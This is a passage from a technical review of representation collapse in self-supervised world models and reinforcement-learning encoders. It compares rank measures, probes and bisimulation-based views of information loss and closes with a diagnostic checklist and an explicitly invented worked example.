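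SIGReg acts on each time step separately, so it doesn't constrain the path of the representation through time. Maes and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive movements of the representation and found that paths became straighter during training. They were even straighter than PLDM's, although PLDM has a smoothness term. Maes and colleagues call this a form of "temporal collapse" and suspect that it helps planning.

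### Why the simplest environment went worst

Maes and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the 192-dimensional Gaussian target is a poor match for Two-Room, where two numbers describe the state, and may leave the representation less structured.

A linear probe recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. The LeWorldModel paper therefore concludes that the planning gap between them does not come from a less informative representation, and points to the dynamics model or the planner instead.

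The two explanations can both be true if the representation encodes the position but has a shape that misleads the planner. A linear probe can pick out the two directions that encode the position and ignore the other 190. The planner's straight-line distance counts all of them, including those along which the sheet of representations folds back on itself to fill the Gaussian. The work by You and colleagues supports this reading, since measuring distance along the curved sheet restored success on distant goals without retraining.

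In Two-Room, the two strongest directions of the encoder trained with action prediction formed an undistorted map of the floor, with an empty band where the wall between the rooms stands. As Ivashkov and colleagues moved the goals further away, planning with this encoder stayed about equally successful, while planning with the SIGReg version deteriorated sharply. Only the action-prediction encoder has collapsed dimensionally by this report's definition, but the two directions it used were all this world required, and it planned better over long distances.

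### A maze in which two features are enough, and fail

A low rank can also coincide with failure in this kind of environment. Touati and colleagues trained agents on recorded data without rewards, then gave them new tasks. For each task, the agent fits the reward as a weighted sum of its learned features and follows the policy it has already learned for those weights. The researchers compared several ways of learning the features, including latent self-prediction with an EMA target.

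The table shows the share of eigenvalues above 0.0001 and the average return. The share is out of 100 features in the maze and 50 elsewhere. The maze has 20 goal-reaching tasks, and the two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped, have four each. All values come from one dataset and ten seeds.

| Features learned by | Maze: rank, return | Walker: rank, return | Quadruped: rank, return |
|---|---|---|---|
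| Latent self-prediction | 32%, 8 | 100%, 76 | 100%, 610 |
| Predicting the next state itself | 15%, 8 | 90%, 527 | 15%, 702 |
| Inverse dynamics | 33%, 4 | 100%, 511 | 30%, 198 |
| Nothing (random network) | 38%, 9 | 100%, 258 | 100%, 685 |
| Laplacian eigenfunctions | 100%, 707 | 100%, 613 | 100%, 505 |

The Laplacian method pulls the features of consecutive states together while a penalty keeps the features uncorrelated and equally strong. In the maze, it and the four other methods with full rank earned returns between 532 and 759, while the five methods with a low rank earned at most 9.

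Touati and colleagues attribute the low ranks to the simplicity of the maze. The agent's two position coordinates, x and y, are enough to satisfy the prediction losses, so training does not push the agent to learn more, and the rank could have been as low as two. But with only those two features, this type of agent can pursue only rewards of the form ax + by. Such a reward is always largest at an edge of the maze, so it cannot describe the task of reaching a point in the middle of a room.

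Whether an agent can reach every position depends on which features it has as well as how many. On a ring of n positions, the features cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) let the same kind of agent reach any position s exactly, because a weighted sum of the two can peak anywhere on the ring. A pair of plain coordinates, x and y, has the same rank but would suit a planner that compares distances, like the one in Two-Room.

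Outside the maze, higher-rank features did not always earn higher returns. On Quadruped, the method whose features had the lowest rank earned the highest return of any method in the study. On Walker, latent self-prediction had full rank and the lowest average return. That low return depends on the dataset, since on data collected by another exploration method, latent self-prediction averaged 596 on Walker, close to the best method's 604. Touati and colleagues report ranks only for the dataset in the table.

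Differences in measurement and data may explain why self-prediction kept full rank on the robots but lost rank in iQRL without quantisation. Touati and colleagues scale every feature vector to a length of √d, so the average eigenvalue is 1, and they count a direction even if its eigenvalue is only a ten-thousandth of that. Their data also stay fixed during training, while iQRL's agent keeps collecting new experience. The preservation result for stop-gradients is not exact when the data change.

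## Can a representation pass the rank tests and still fail the agent?

An encoder can use most of its dimensions and still lose information an agent needs, a failure called selective information loss. Latent self-prediction risks this because the features that best predict their own next values may not be the ones the agent needs.

### Which differences an agent needs

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls a representation control-sufficient if it preserves the information needed for optimal decisions. Bisimulation gives a precise test of which differences between states matter. In a deterministic world, two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward and every action leads from them to states that are also bisimilar. Any sequence of actions then earns the same rewards from both states, so an agent loses nothing by treating them as one.

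Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, replace this yes-or-no relation with a distance. For a deterministic world with next state f(s, a), one form of it is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,d\big(f(s,a),f(s',a)\big)\Big]$$

Bisimilar states have distance zero, and any difference that can affect rewards makes the distance positive.

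Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, tested the idea on pictures containing zero to eight objects. An action adds or removes one object, and the agent earns a reward only at one count. If that count is four, pictures with four objects differ from all others immediately. Pictures with three objects differ from pictures with five one step later, because adding an object earns the reward only when there are three. Longer sequences of actions separate all nine counts in the same way. The shape, colour and position of the objects never matter, so an agent may discard them.

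Yu and colleagues prove that an encoder cannot give non-bisimilar observations the same representation if it predicts both rewards and its own next representations without error. If two observations shared a representation, the reward predictor would give them the same reward, and the latent predictor would send them to the same next representation after every action. Their rewards would then match after every sequence of actions, which makes them bisimilar. The proof requires both losses to reach zero in a deterministic world. In the experiment, training on both losses produced nine clusters, one per count. Reward prediction alone gave three coarse groups, and latent prediction alone collapsed everything into one cluster. The clusters sometimes spread out during training, so the plots show the moments when they were most compact.

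### A visible bit that prediction ignores

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, asks what happens without rewards. The study sorts features by whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward. A driver's surroundings contain all four kinds:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls it | The car's speed | The volume of the radio |
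| The agent does not control it | The colour of a traffic light | The shape of the clouds |

The traffic light is the difficult case. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), an earlier method called Denoised MDP used the same four groups but counted information as useful only if it was both controllable and related to reward, which would exclude the light.

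Pendharkar's main environment shows 12-by-12-pixel grey images. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner displays one bit, and the rest is a striped pattern that moves in a fixed way. In the traffic-light case, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. An agent that can see the bit can earn 1 at every step, while one that can't averages 0.5.

A predictability parameter sets the probability that the bit keeps its value at the next step. At 1 the bit never changes, and at 0.5 its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bit determines the reward at every setting, so the parameter changes how predictable the bit is without changing its relevance to the reward.

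The study trained the same encoder, with 128 outputs, on six objectives. The five JEPA objectives used an EMA target and VICReg-style variance and covariance terms. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy in predicting the bit, averaged over three seeds; chance is 0.50. The uncontrollable bit was a coin flip.

| Objective | Uncontrollable, relevant bit | The same in a gridworld | Controllable, relevant bit |
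|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA, predictor receives the action | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| JEPA with a controllability term | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| JEPA with inverse dynamics | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.00 (near-optimal actions) |
| JEPA with reward prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first environment, the encoders that lost the uncontrollable bit had an effective rank between 38 and 42. One bit needs only one direction, so losing it would lower an effective rank of 40 by about one, which is less than the spread between the objectives. Widening the encoder from 16 to 1,024 outputs raised plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56.

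What an inverse dynamics model learns depends on the policy that collected the data. Random actions contain no information about a bit the agent can't control. When the data came from a policy that usually chose the right action, predicting the action meant identifying the bit, and accuracy on the bit rose to 1.00.

Reward prediction kept both relevant bits and dropped both irrelevant ones, whereas reconstruction kept all four. Reward prediction also needed few labels. Its accuracy was 0.72 with rewards on 1% of the 20,000 training transitions, 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar counts 2% as recovery because 0.77 passes a preset threshold of 0.75, but complete recovery took 5%, or 1,000 transitions.

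A low rank is just as hard to interpret, as the gridworld results show. The gridworld's images are simple, and effective rank stayed between 2.75 and 4.61 for every objective. The encoder trained with reconstruction had a rank of 3.30 and preserved the bit perfectly, whereas encoders of rank 40 in the other environment had lost it.

The bisimulation distance between the two values of the bit is 1, because the same action earns a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Pendharkar calls this the on-policy distance, but a version that averaged over a random policy's actions would be zero, since that policy earns 0.5 on average in both states. The bit matters here because the distance compares the two states action by action.

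Unpredictability doesn't explain all the results. The action toggles a controllable bit, so a JEPA that receives the action could predict the bit's next value from its current one, yet the probe still scored 0.51. Pendharkar writes that every objective handles this case, but the study's own results contradict that. Perhaps the moving background, which fills 135 of the 144 pixels, offered enough predictable variation for the model to keep the loss low without encoding the patch. Better evidence for the role of predictability comes from a third environment, where JEPA's accuracy was 1.00 for a constant bit and 0.61 for a coin flip, while reconstruction stayed at 1.00.

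These worlds are all small and synthetic, and the study reports probe accuracy, not the rewards an agent would earn. Pendharkar makes no claim about how often the failure occurs in large pretrained models or natural data.

### When an unpredictable feature survives

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, reply that a traffic light can be worth representing even if no one can predict it, because it helps to predict the traffic. They prove that, under idealised training, a JEPA selects a whole set of features S, limited by the capacity of the representation. It selects the set whose current values Y_t(S) carry the most information about their own next values:

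$$S^*=\arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Suppose a light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if it is green. Neither the light's next colour nor the cyclist's next movement can be predicted from its own current state. Together, though, the light and the cyclist carry one bit about their future, because the light's current colour determines what the cyclist does next. If the encoder has room for only two bits and the scene contains two background bits that never change, the encoder keeps the background, which carries two bits about its own future, and drops the light and the cyclist.

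Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of small photographs and an encoder with three outputs. A light took one of two values at random at every step and influenced which of two photographs would be replaced in the next frame. The more reliably the light determined the replacement, the better a probe could read the light's value from the representation. Pendharkar's bit, by contrast, affected nothing else in the picture.

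Pendharkar's result is compatible with an earlier theorem about rewards that depend only on the state. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that a representation is sufficient for every such reward function if it carries as much information as possible, together with the action, about the next representation. With these rewards, a good or bad outcome has to appear in a state that the encoder can try to predict. Pendharkar's reward depends on whether the action matches the bit, and the next image doesn't show whether it did.

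The same analysis gives counterexamples for two other objectives, inverse dynamics and predicting future states without the action. Inverse dynamics can miss whatever the agent doesn't control, like the drifting dot in Ivashkov and colleagues' experiment. In a game where a paddle catches falling fruit, Rakelly and colleagues found that inverse dynamics represented the fruit's position poorly and that agents using it learned more slowly and scored less. Predicting future states without the action can miss anything the agent fully controls. When the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, a probe predicted the gripper's state only about as well as chance.

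Very predictable features can also crowd out useful ones. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained encoders on images of three dots, one of them stationary and one controlled by actions. Latent prediction with VICReg or SimCLR losses captured only the stationary dot, while inverse dynamics captured the controlled dot but not the stationary one. Levy and colleagues also cite a world model of *Pong* that represented the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

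### Losing the effects of actions

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure that they call causal dynamics information collapse, in which the model predicts nearly the same change in its representation for two actions with different physical effects. VICReg and SIGReg don't prevent this, because they constrain the distribution of representations over a batch regardless of which action led to which change.

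Qiao and colleagues measured the problem by running the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 simulator states and comparing the distances between the predicted changes with the distances between the physical outcomes. In Two-Room, the rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel. Their own method raised it to 0.53, which is still moderate.

AVL-JEPA trains in two stages:

1. Add a network that predicts the executed actions from the change in representation, and train it along with the usual prediction loss and SIGReg.
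2. Freeze this action network, add slight noise to some input images, and train the model to predict the clean future representation from the noisy input. The action loss stays active, so the encoder can't match noisy and clean inputs simply by discarding information.

On clean images, planning success rose from 88.4% to 93.2% in Two-Room and from 73.2% to 78.2% on OGBench-Cube, stayed at 96.0% on Push-T, and fell by about one percentage point on Reacher. The differences were much larger on disturbed images. With strong pixel noise, LeWorldModel's success on Push-T dropped to 15.3%, while AVL-JEPA's was 81.5%.

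Part of that gain probably comes from training on noisy images, which LeWorldModel's training did not include. When Qiao and colleagues added noise to Push-T images, the action sequence with the largest predicted effect stayed the same in 45% of cases for LeWorldModel, in 76% after the first stage alone, and in 93% after both stages. Learning to predict actions thus made the model more stable even before it was trained on noisy images.

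Moving distractors can cause a loss of information that rank does detect. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates controllable from uncontrollable information. On Reacher with distractors, LeWorldModel's participation ratio fell by a factor of 21.5, compared with 3.3 for CF-JEPA. A decoder trained on LeWorldModel's representations could no longer reconstruct the robot arm.

### Information that is present but mixed

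An agent can also fail because the information is in an inconvenient form. Suppose a world has two independent quantities, s₁ and s₂, and an encoder returns

$$z=\Big(\tfrac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

Adding and subtracting the outputs recovers both quantities, so no information is lost, but each output mixes the two. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) measures this mixing by pairing each output with the true quantity it follows most closely and averaging the rank correlations. For Gaussian quantities, the encoder above scores about 0.69, compared with 1 for an unmixed encoder.

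A nonlinear decoder trained to recover the full state measures information loss separately from mixing. On OGBench, the PLDM world model scored an R² of 0.989 with this decoder but 0.485 on the mixing measure. The model had kept nearly all the information about the state, but in a mixed form.

Liu and colleagues prove that their objective can separate the quantities if observations determine the state and different actions change the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. For d quantities, the second condition requires 2d + 1 actions with distinct effects. In simulations, the average correlation rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with fifty.

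Mixing isn't always harmful. The encoder above only rotates and reflects the two quantities, so all straight-line distances stay the same and a planner that uses them would behave identically. In several tests, long-range predictions were more stable with separated representations, but Liu and colleagues present this only as an association.

Mixing can harm an agent when it distorts the distances its planner uses. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) shows this with a simulated cup on a table. A light push slides the cup 0.06 units, while a hard push slides it 0.12 but tips it over with probability 0.8, after which no action has any effect. Encoders trained with an EMA target, VICReg or LeWorldModel's losses placed tipped cups among upright ones in a two-dimensional projection. Yet VICReg and LeWorldModel had effective ranks of 25 to 32 out of 32 in Hu's four small environments.

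For goals three steps away, all three planned successfully in at least 96% of the cup trials. For goals 40 steps away, they failed in 38% to 52% of trials, mostly by tipping the cup. Replacing the learned predictor with the exact physics didn't help, as VICReg then failed in 46% of trials and LeWorldModel in 54%, so the distances were at fault. Hu doesn't report a probe for whether the cup had tipped, and a two-dimensional projection can hide separation in the other 30 dimensions. The success at short range suggests the encoders had kept the information, at least near the goal.

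Hu's alternative, Sense, learns a distance with a direction:

$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i\max(0,\;y_i-x_i)$$

The distance between two states depends on direction. For x = (0, 0) and y = (1, −3), it is 1 from x to y and 3 from y to x. Training shortens the distance from each state to later states in the same recording. An upright cup can tip over but never returns upright, so the distance from tipped to upright becomes large. The planner adds the distances in both directions, which steers it away from tipping. Sense had no failures at 40 steps in the cup world, although it still failed in 33% of the longest pendulum trials. Its effective rank was only 6 to 18, so choosing the encoder with the highest rank would have given a worse planner.

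You et al. had already fixed long-range planning in Two-Room by changing only the planner's distance. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that the original measure, the straight-line distance between representations, stopped growing with true distance at about 80 units and shrank beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore reduce the planner's distance to it. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two recorded frames were and used its output as the planner's distance. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%.

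Among Singh's checkpoints, one with an effective rank of 18.6 reached 66% of distant goals with the original distance, while one with an effective rank of 67.8 reached 26%. Their training setups differed in several other ways, and each had a single seed. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found that prediction loss on validation data was also a poor predictor of planning success, with a rank correlation of 0.024 across SIGReg world models.

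### Is discarding unpredictable detail a fault?

Designers want these objectives to discard unpredictable detail. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* says a common reason to prefer JEPAs to reconstruction is that JEPAs prioritize abstract features. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that suppressing superficial visual detail can make decisions more robust and accurate. A robot doesn't need to know exactly how the leaves behind a road flicker, and an encoder that records this has less capacity to represent the road.

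Pendharkar agrees that discarding unpredictable features is intentional and useful, and objects only to the assumption that such features are always irrelevant. Reconstruction avoids this problem, but it also keeps irrelevant detail such as leaves. The disagreement is therefore about how often a feature is unpredictable, decisive for the agent, and unhelpful for predicting anything else the encoder represents.

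Important features of the physical world usually have visible consequences. If the training data include cars that run red lights and crash, the light's colour helps to predict the crash. But if all the data come from careful drivers and the predictor receives their actions, it can already predict from the braking that the car will stop, so the light may add little. An encoder could then lose the light's colour even though every driver in the data relied on it.

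The reward must be known for bisimulation to determine which details are safe to drop. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) removes the reward term and treats states as equivalent if they evolve similarly under the same actions, which helps filter out distractors. By that rule, the two values of Pendharkar's coin-flip bit are equivalent, because the future images look the same after either one.

If some rewards are available, labelling a few transitions may be enough, as it was in Pendharkar's experiment. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation by controllability and reward relevance, then predicts the reward from both reward-relevant groups, including the one the agent doesn't control. Its normalised score was 14% higher than that of the pretrained world model it started from.

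An agent that will receive its tasks later has no reward to train on. As a substitute, Yu and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the 256 outputs of a fixed random linear function of the image. The encoder then kept the objects' positions and some of their colour and shape, but its representations no longer formed clusters by the number of objects.

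## How should one check an encoder for collapse?

No single number identifies collapse, so a check has to combine several measurements. Their order matters because some can be interpreted only after others. For example, the rank of the encoder's outputs means little until their scale is known.

### Inputs and layers

The first step is to hold out a set of inputs and use the same set for every check during training. It should contain at least ten times as many inputs as the layer has outputs, because a small sample makes the spectrum look steeper than it is. For image networks with 2,048 outputs, Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final rank. The effective rank needed more images to settle than a threshold rank did. For an agent, the states should come from many episodes, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

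Changing the inputs can change the rank even if the encoder stays the same. When Garrido and colleagues measured their networks on datasets other than ImageNet, the effective rank fell by around 50%, while a threshold rank hardly changed. They attribute this to some features being rarer in the new images, which shrinks the associated singular values. It is therefore worth logging both kinds of rank. If only the effective rank falls, the variance has probably shifted between directions, but if both fall, the encoder has probably lost directions.

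The next step is to record both the representation and the embedding. In *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching*, Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth (2026) trained several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same encoder and projector. Their own method, ScoreCLR, uses a small extra network to estimate how to spread the embeddings out. ScoreCLR's embeddings had an effective rank of 229 out of 256, compared with 96 for SimCLR. But the representations, which practitioners keep, had almost the same rank (332 and 336 out of 512), and SimCLR was slightly more accurate.

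In an agent, the actor and the critic need separate measurements because one can collapse while the other looks normal. Recording the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions also helps. Moalla and colleagues found that these inputs could keep growing while the size of the layer's outputs stayed stable, because more and more units were dying. If training uses an EMA target, the measurements should come from the trained encoder, not its slower copy, as in Pendharkar's study.

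### Scale, spectrum and rank

The first things to compute are the standard deviation of each output, the total variance and the squared length of the mean output. If the total variance is tiny compared with the squared length of the mean, the encoder has probably collapsed completely, whatever its ranks are.

A small standard deviation is only a warning, though. In *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods*, Goulão and Oliveira (2022) ran similar checks on encoders pretrained on Atari frames. The average standard deviation was 0.18 for MoCo, a contrastive method, and 0.98 for DINO. Yet MoCo's encoder did better on their probing task, and agents that started from it learned faster than those that started from DINO's.

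The next step is to plot the spectrum on a logarithmic scale. A sudden drop suggests missing directions, while a gradual decline suggests that the encoder uses its directions unequally. One effective rank and one threshold rank, such as the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, are then enough to track changes over time. The formulas and the choice of whether to subtract the mean should stay the same for the whole run.

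### Points of comparison

An encoder's rank can be compared with that of the same network before training. Random features often have a high rank, so a fall from this level can be harmless, but the untrained network is a useful baseline for probes. Goulão and Oliveira trained a linear layer on each frozen encoder to predict the recorded player's actions, and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On the game *Freeway*, the untrained encoder scored 0.68 and the best pretrained one 0.70, so pretraining had added almost nothing. On *Chopper Command*, the best pretrained encoder scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for the untrained one.

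An encoder can also be compared with its own earlier checkpoints, but the very first ones can be misleading. In the Atari experiments of Lyle and colleagues, feature rank tended to rise strongly early in training in games with frequent rewards. In most games it declined after the first checkpoint, which was at 10 million frames. Later ranks should therefore be compared with the highest rank since learning got under way.

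In a simulator, one may also know the dimension of the true state. If the state has ten independent continuous quantities and the representation varies along only six directions, the encoder must have lost some information about the state. Variation along ten or more directions doesn't show that the encoder kept everything, because a nonlinear encoder can spread a few quantities across many directions.

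### Probes

None of these measurements shows what information the directions contain, so the next step is to list the quantities the task needs and train a linear probe to predict each one. If a linear probe fails and a small nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but can't be decoded linearly.

Probe scores need a lower and an upper reference point. Chance performance and the untrained network's score give the lower one, and the score of a network of the same design trained on the labels gives the upper one. Pendharkar used such a supervised reference and ran all probes on data from a separate random seed. He also estimated the mutual information between the representation and the feature, as a second test that doesn't depend on a linear classifier.

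Accuracy should also be checked for each seed, because an average can make a mix of success and failure look like partial success. In Pendharkar's experiments, one objective recovered a controllable bit with an average accuracy of 0.67, but one seed had reached 1.00 and the others had stayed near chance.

A good probe score at one checkpoint does not guarantee a good score at the next. Levy and colleagues' theory predicts that an encoder with limited capacity can switch to a different set of features when a group of mutually predictive features grows too large to fit, even if each feature is as predictable as before. It also predicts that an extra loss will strengthen features related to its target at the expense of others. For example, training an encoder to reconstruct wind measurements should help it represent a flag, but may push out an unrelated feature. After any change to the loss,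 one should therefore rerun all the probes, including those for quantities the change was not meant to affect.

### States from old and new policies

An agent's data change as it learns, so one should measure the rank of its representations on both a fixed set of states from earlier policies and a fresh set from the current one. If the rank falls only on the fresh set, the agent may be visiting fewer kinds of situation. If it falls only on the fixed set, the encoder has stopped separating states it used to separate, which will matter if the agent meets them again. A fall on both sets suggests a problem with the encoder itself.

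A check on a reinforcement learning agent should also test whether its network can still learn, because feature rank alone does not show this. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports cases where a network's feature rank rose while its ability to fit the outputs of randomly initialised networks declined.

Moalla and colleagues use the capacity-loss test of Lyle and colleagues, but reset the optimiser first. On Atari, they train a copy of the network once on a fixed set of 36,000 steps. Capacity loss alone can mislead, since in the game *Phoenix* the critics of agents that never collapsed ended with a higher capacity loss than the critics of agents that did.

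### From readings to verdicts

The table gives the most likely verdict for each pattern of readings.

| Verdict | Scale of the outputs | Spectrum and ranks | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | Variation close to zero compared with the mean output | Ignore them, since they may be high | Near chance for everything |
| Dimensional collapse | Often normal | Sharp drop in the spectrum; both ranks far below their earlier peak or below the dimension of the true state | Some needed quantities get worse |
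| Low-dimensional world | Normal, or some outputs nearly constant | Few directions, but no fewer than the true state needs; stable over time | All needed quantities remain readable |
| Selective information loss | Normal | High and stable | One needed quantity near chance, the others good |
| Healthy | Normal | Stable, or changing slowly | All needed quantities near the supervised ceiling |

The encoder in the third row has also collapsed dimensionally by the formal definition, but the collapse is harmless. When the true dimension is unknown, only the probes reliably distinguish it from the encoder in the second row. The last two rows also differ only in their probe results. If the agent plans by measuring distances between representations, those distances need a separate test even when the encoder is judged healthy, because a probe can recover information that the planner cannot use.

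### A worked example

Suppose a simulated warehouse robot has an encoder with 512 outputs that learns only by predicting its own next representation. The robot must avoid a forklift and may pass a gate only when a lamp is green. The lamp changes at random. The simulator's state consists of ten numbers. The fixed set and the fresh set each contain 20,000 states. All the numbers in the table are invented.

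| Reading | Untrained | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | – | 48 | 12 | 19 |
| Total variance | 430 | 484 | 480 | 495 |
| Typical standard deviation of an output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Directions for 99% of the variance, fixed set | 250 | 120 | 30 | 112 |
| Effective rank, fixed set | 327 | 213 | 39 | 200 |
| Effective rank, fresh set | – | 180 | 36 | 140 |
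| Robot position, R² of probe | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Forklift position, R² of probe | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Lamp colour, accuracy of probe (chance 0.50) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Successful deliveries | 4% | 62% | 35% | 55% |

At checkpoint 1, both ranks are well below those of the untrained network, but the probes for the two positions have improved greatly and the lamp probe has dropped by only two points. The encoder looks healthy, and the lower ranks probably reflect the change from random features to learned ones.

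By checkpoint 2, the loss has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, so anyone selecting by loss would choose this checkpoint. The standard deviations haven't changed, and the loss divided by the total variance has also improved, from 10% to 2.5%. Only the spectrum reveals the problem, because thirty directions now have a variance of about 16 each and the other 482 have about 0.0001. Thirty directions would be plenty for a state of ten numbers, but the probe for the forklift has failed. The rank has fallen on both sets of states, so a narrower range of situations can't explain the drop. This is dimensional collapse, and the loss probably fell because the encoder stopped encoding the forklift, which is hard to predict.

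The researchers then add a covariance penalty and continue training. At checkpoint 3, the effective rank and the forklift probe have both recovered. The loss is higher than at checkpoint 2, although the encoder is better. The effective rank is lower on the fresh set (140) than on the fixed set (200), most likely because the robot now follows a few efficient routes.

The lamp probe is still at chance, while the untrained network scored 0.88, so training has removed information that random weights had preserved. This loss was already present at checkpoint 2, but the wider collapse made it easy to overlook. The diagnosis is now selective information loss. A stronger covariance penalty would probably not help, but training on some reward labels might, as it did in Pendharkar's experiments.

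### Settings in published studies

The table lists the settings that six studies used to measure rank.

| Study | Layer | Inputs | Rank | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | Embedding, 2,048 outputs | 25,600 images | Effective rank | After training |
| Marouani and colleagues | Representation (512) and embedding (256) | 10,000 validation images | Effective rank | After training |
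| Pendharkar | Representation, 128 outputs | 4,000 evaluation transitions | Effective rank | With every probe |
| Kumar and colleagues | Last hidden layer of the value network, 512 units on Atari | A minibatch from the dataset or replay buffer | srank, 1% tolerance | Throughout training |
| Lyle and colleagues | Last hidden layer | 50,000 transitions from the replay buffer, in the comparison of 57 games | Count above an absolute cutoff | At checkpoints, the first at 10 million frames |
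| Moalla and colleagues | Last hidden layer of actor and critic, 512 units on Atari and 64 on robots | Latest batch of play: 1,024 states on Atari, 2,048 on robots | PCA rank, 99% of variance, plus four others | Every 0.1% of training |

The replay buffer stores the agent's recent experience, so it mixes states from several policies. Moalla and colleagues measure rank only on states from the current policy.

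Their Atari sample is small for a layer of 512 units. If all 512 directions had equal variance, 1,024 independent states would give a participation ratio of only about 341. The real states are also far from independent, since they come from eight games running in parallel, with 128 consecutive steps from each. These readings can show a collapse to single digits but are less suited to comparing two healthy networks.

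Measuring an agent's representation often during training is worth the small amount of extra compute. Moalla and colleagues found that representations deteriorated gradually before they collapsed, and that agents could not recover afterwards. On Atari, they logged rank about every 100,000 steps and measured capacity loss, which takes more compute, only 41 times per run.

### Why there is no universal threshold

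Pendharkar calls a feature selectively lost only when the encoder's effective rank is above 5, but warns that this cutoff suits only the main environment. In the simpler gridworld, even the encoders that kept the feature had lower ranks.

The same rank can also mean different things for different methods. In Marouani and colleagues' comparison, LeJEPA had the lowest embedding rank, 58 out of 256, and the highest linear-probe accuracy, 89.7%. With the same encoder, data and projector, a modified ScoreCLR had a similar rank of 51 in one run, but its accuracy was 3.3 points below that of the standard version. In another run, its rank was 25 and its accuracy was 5.6 points below the standard version's.

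The number of directions an agent's representation needs depends on the task. The single-digit ranks at which Moalla and colleagues saw PPO fail on Atari may reflect the number of actions in those games. On several other tasks, the representations never became that poor, so they could not find the rank at which PPO fails. They also note that it is hard to distinguish a low rank that helps an agent generalise from one that makes it confuse different states.

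Comparing a run's ranks with their own earlier values is therefore a better way to detect collapse than using any fixed threshold. One reasonable rule is to rerun every probe whenever either rank falls to half its highest value since the early phase of training. The choice of half is a judgement that no study has tested. The probes should also run at regular intervals, because selective information loss leaves the rank unchanged.
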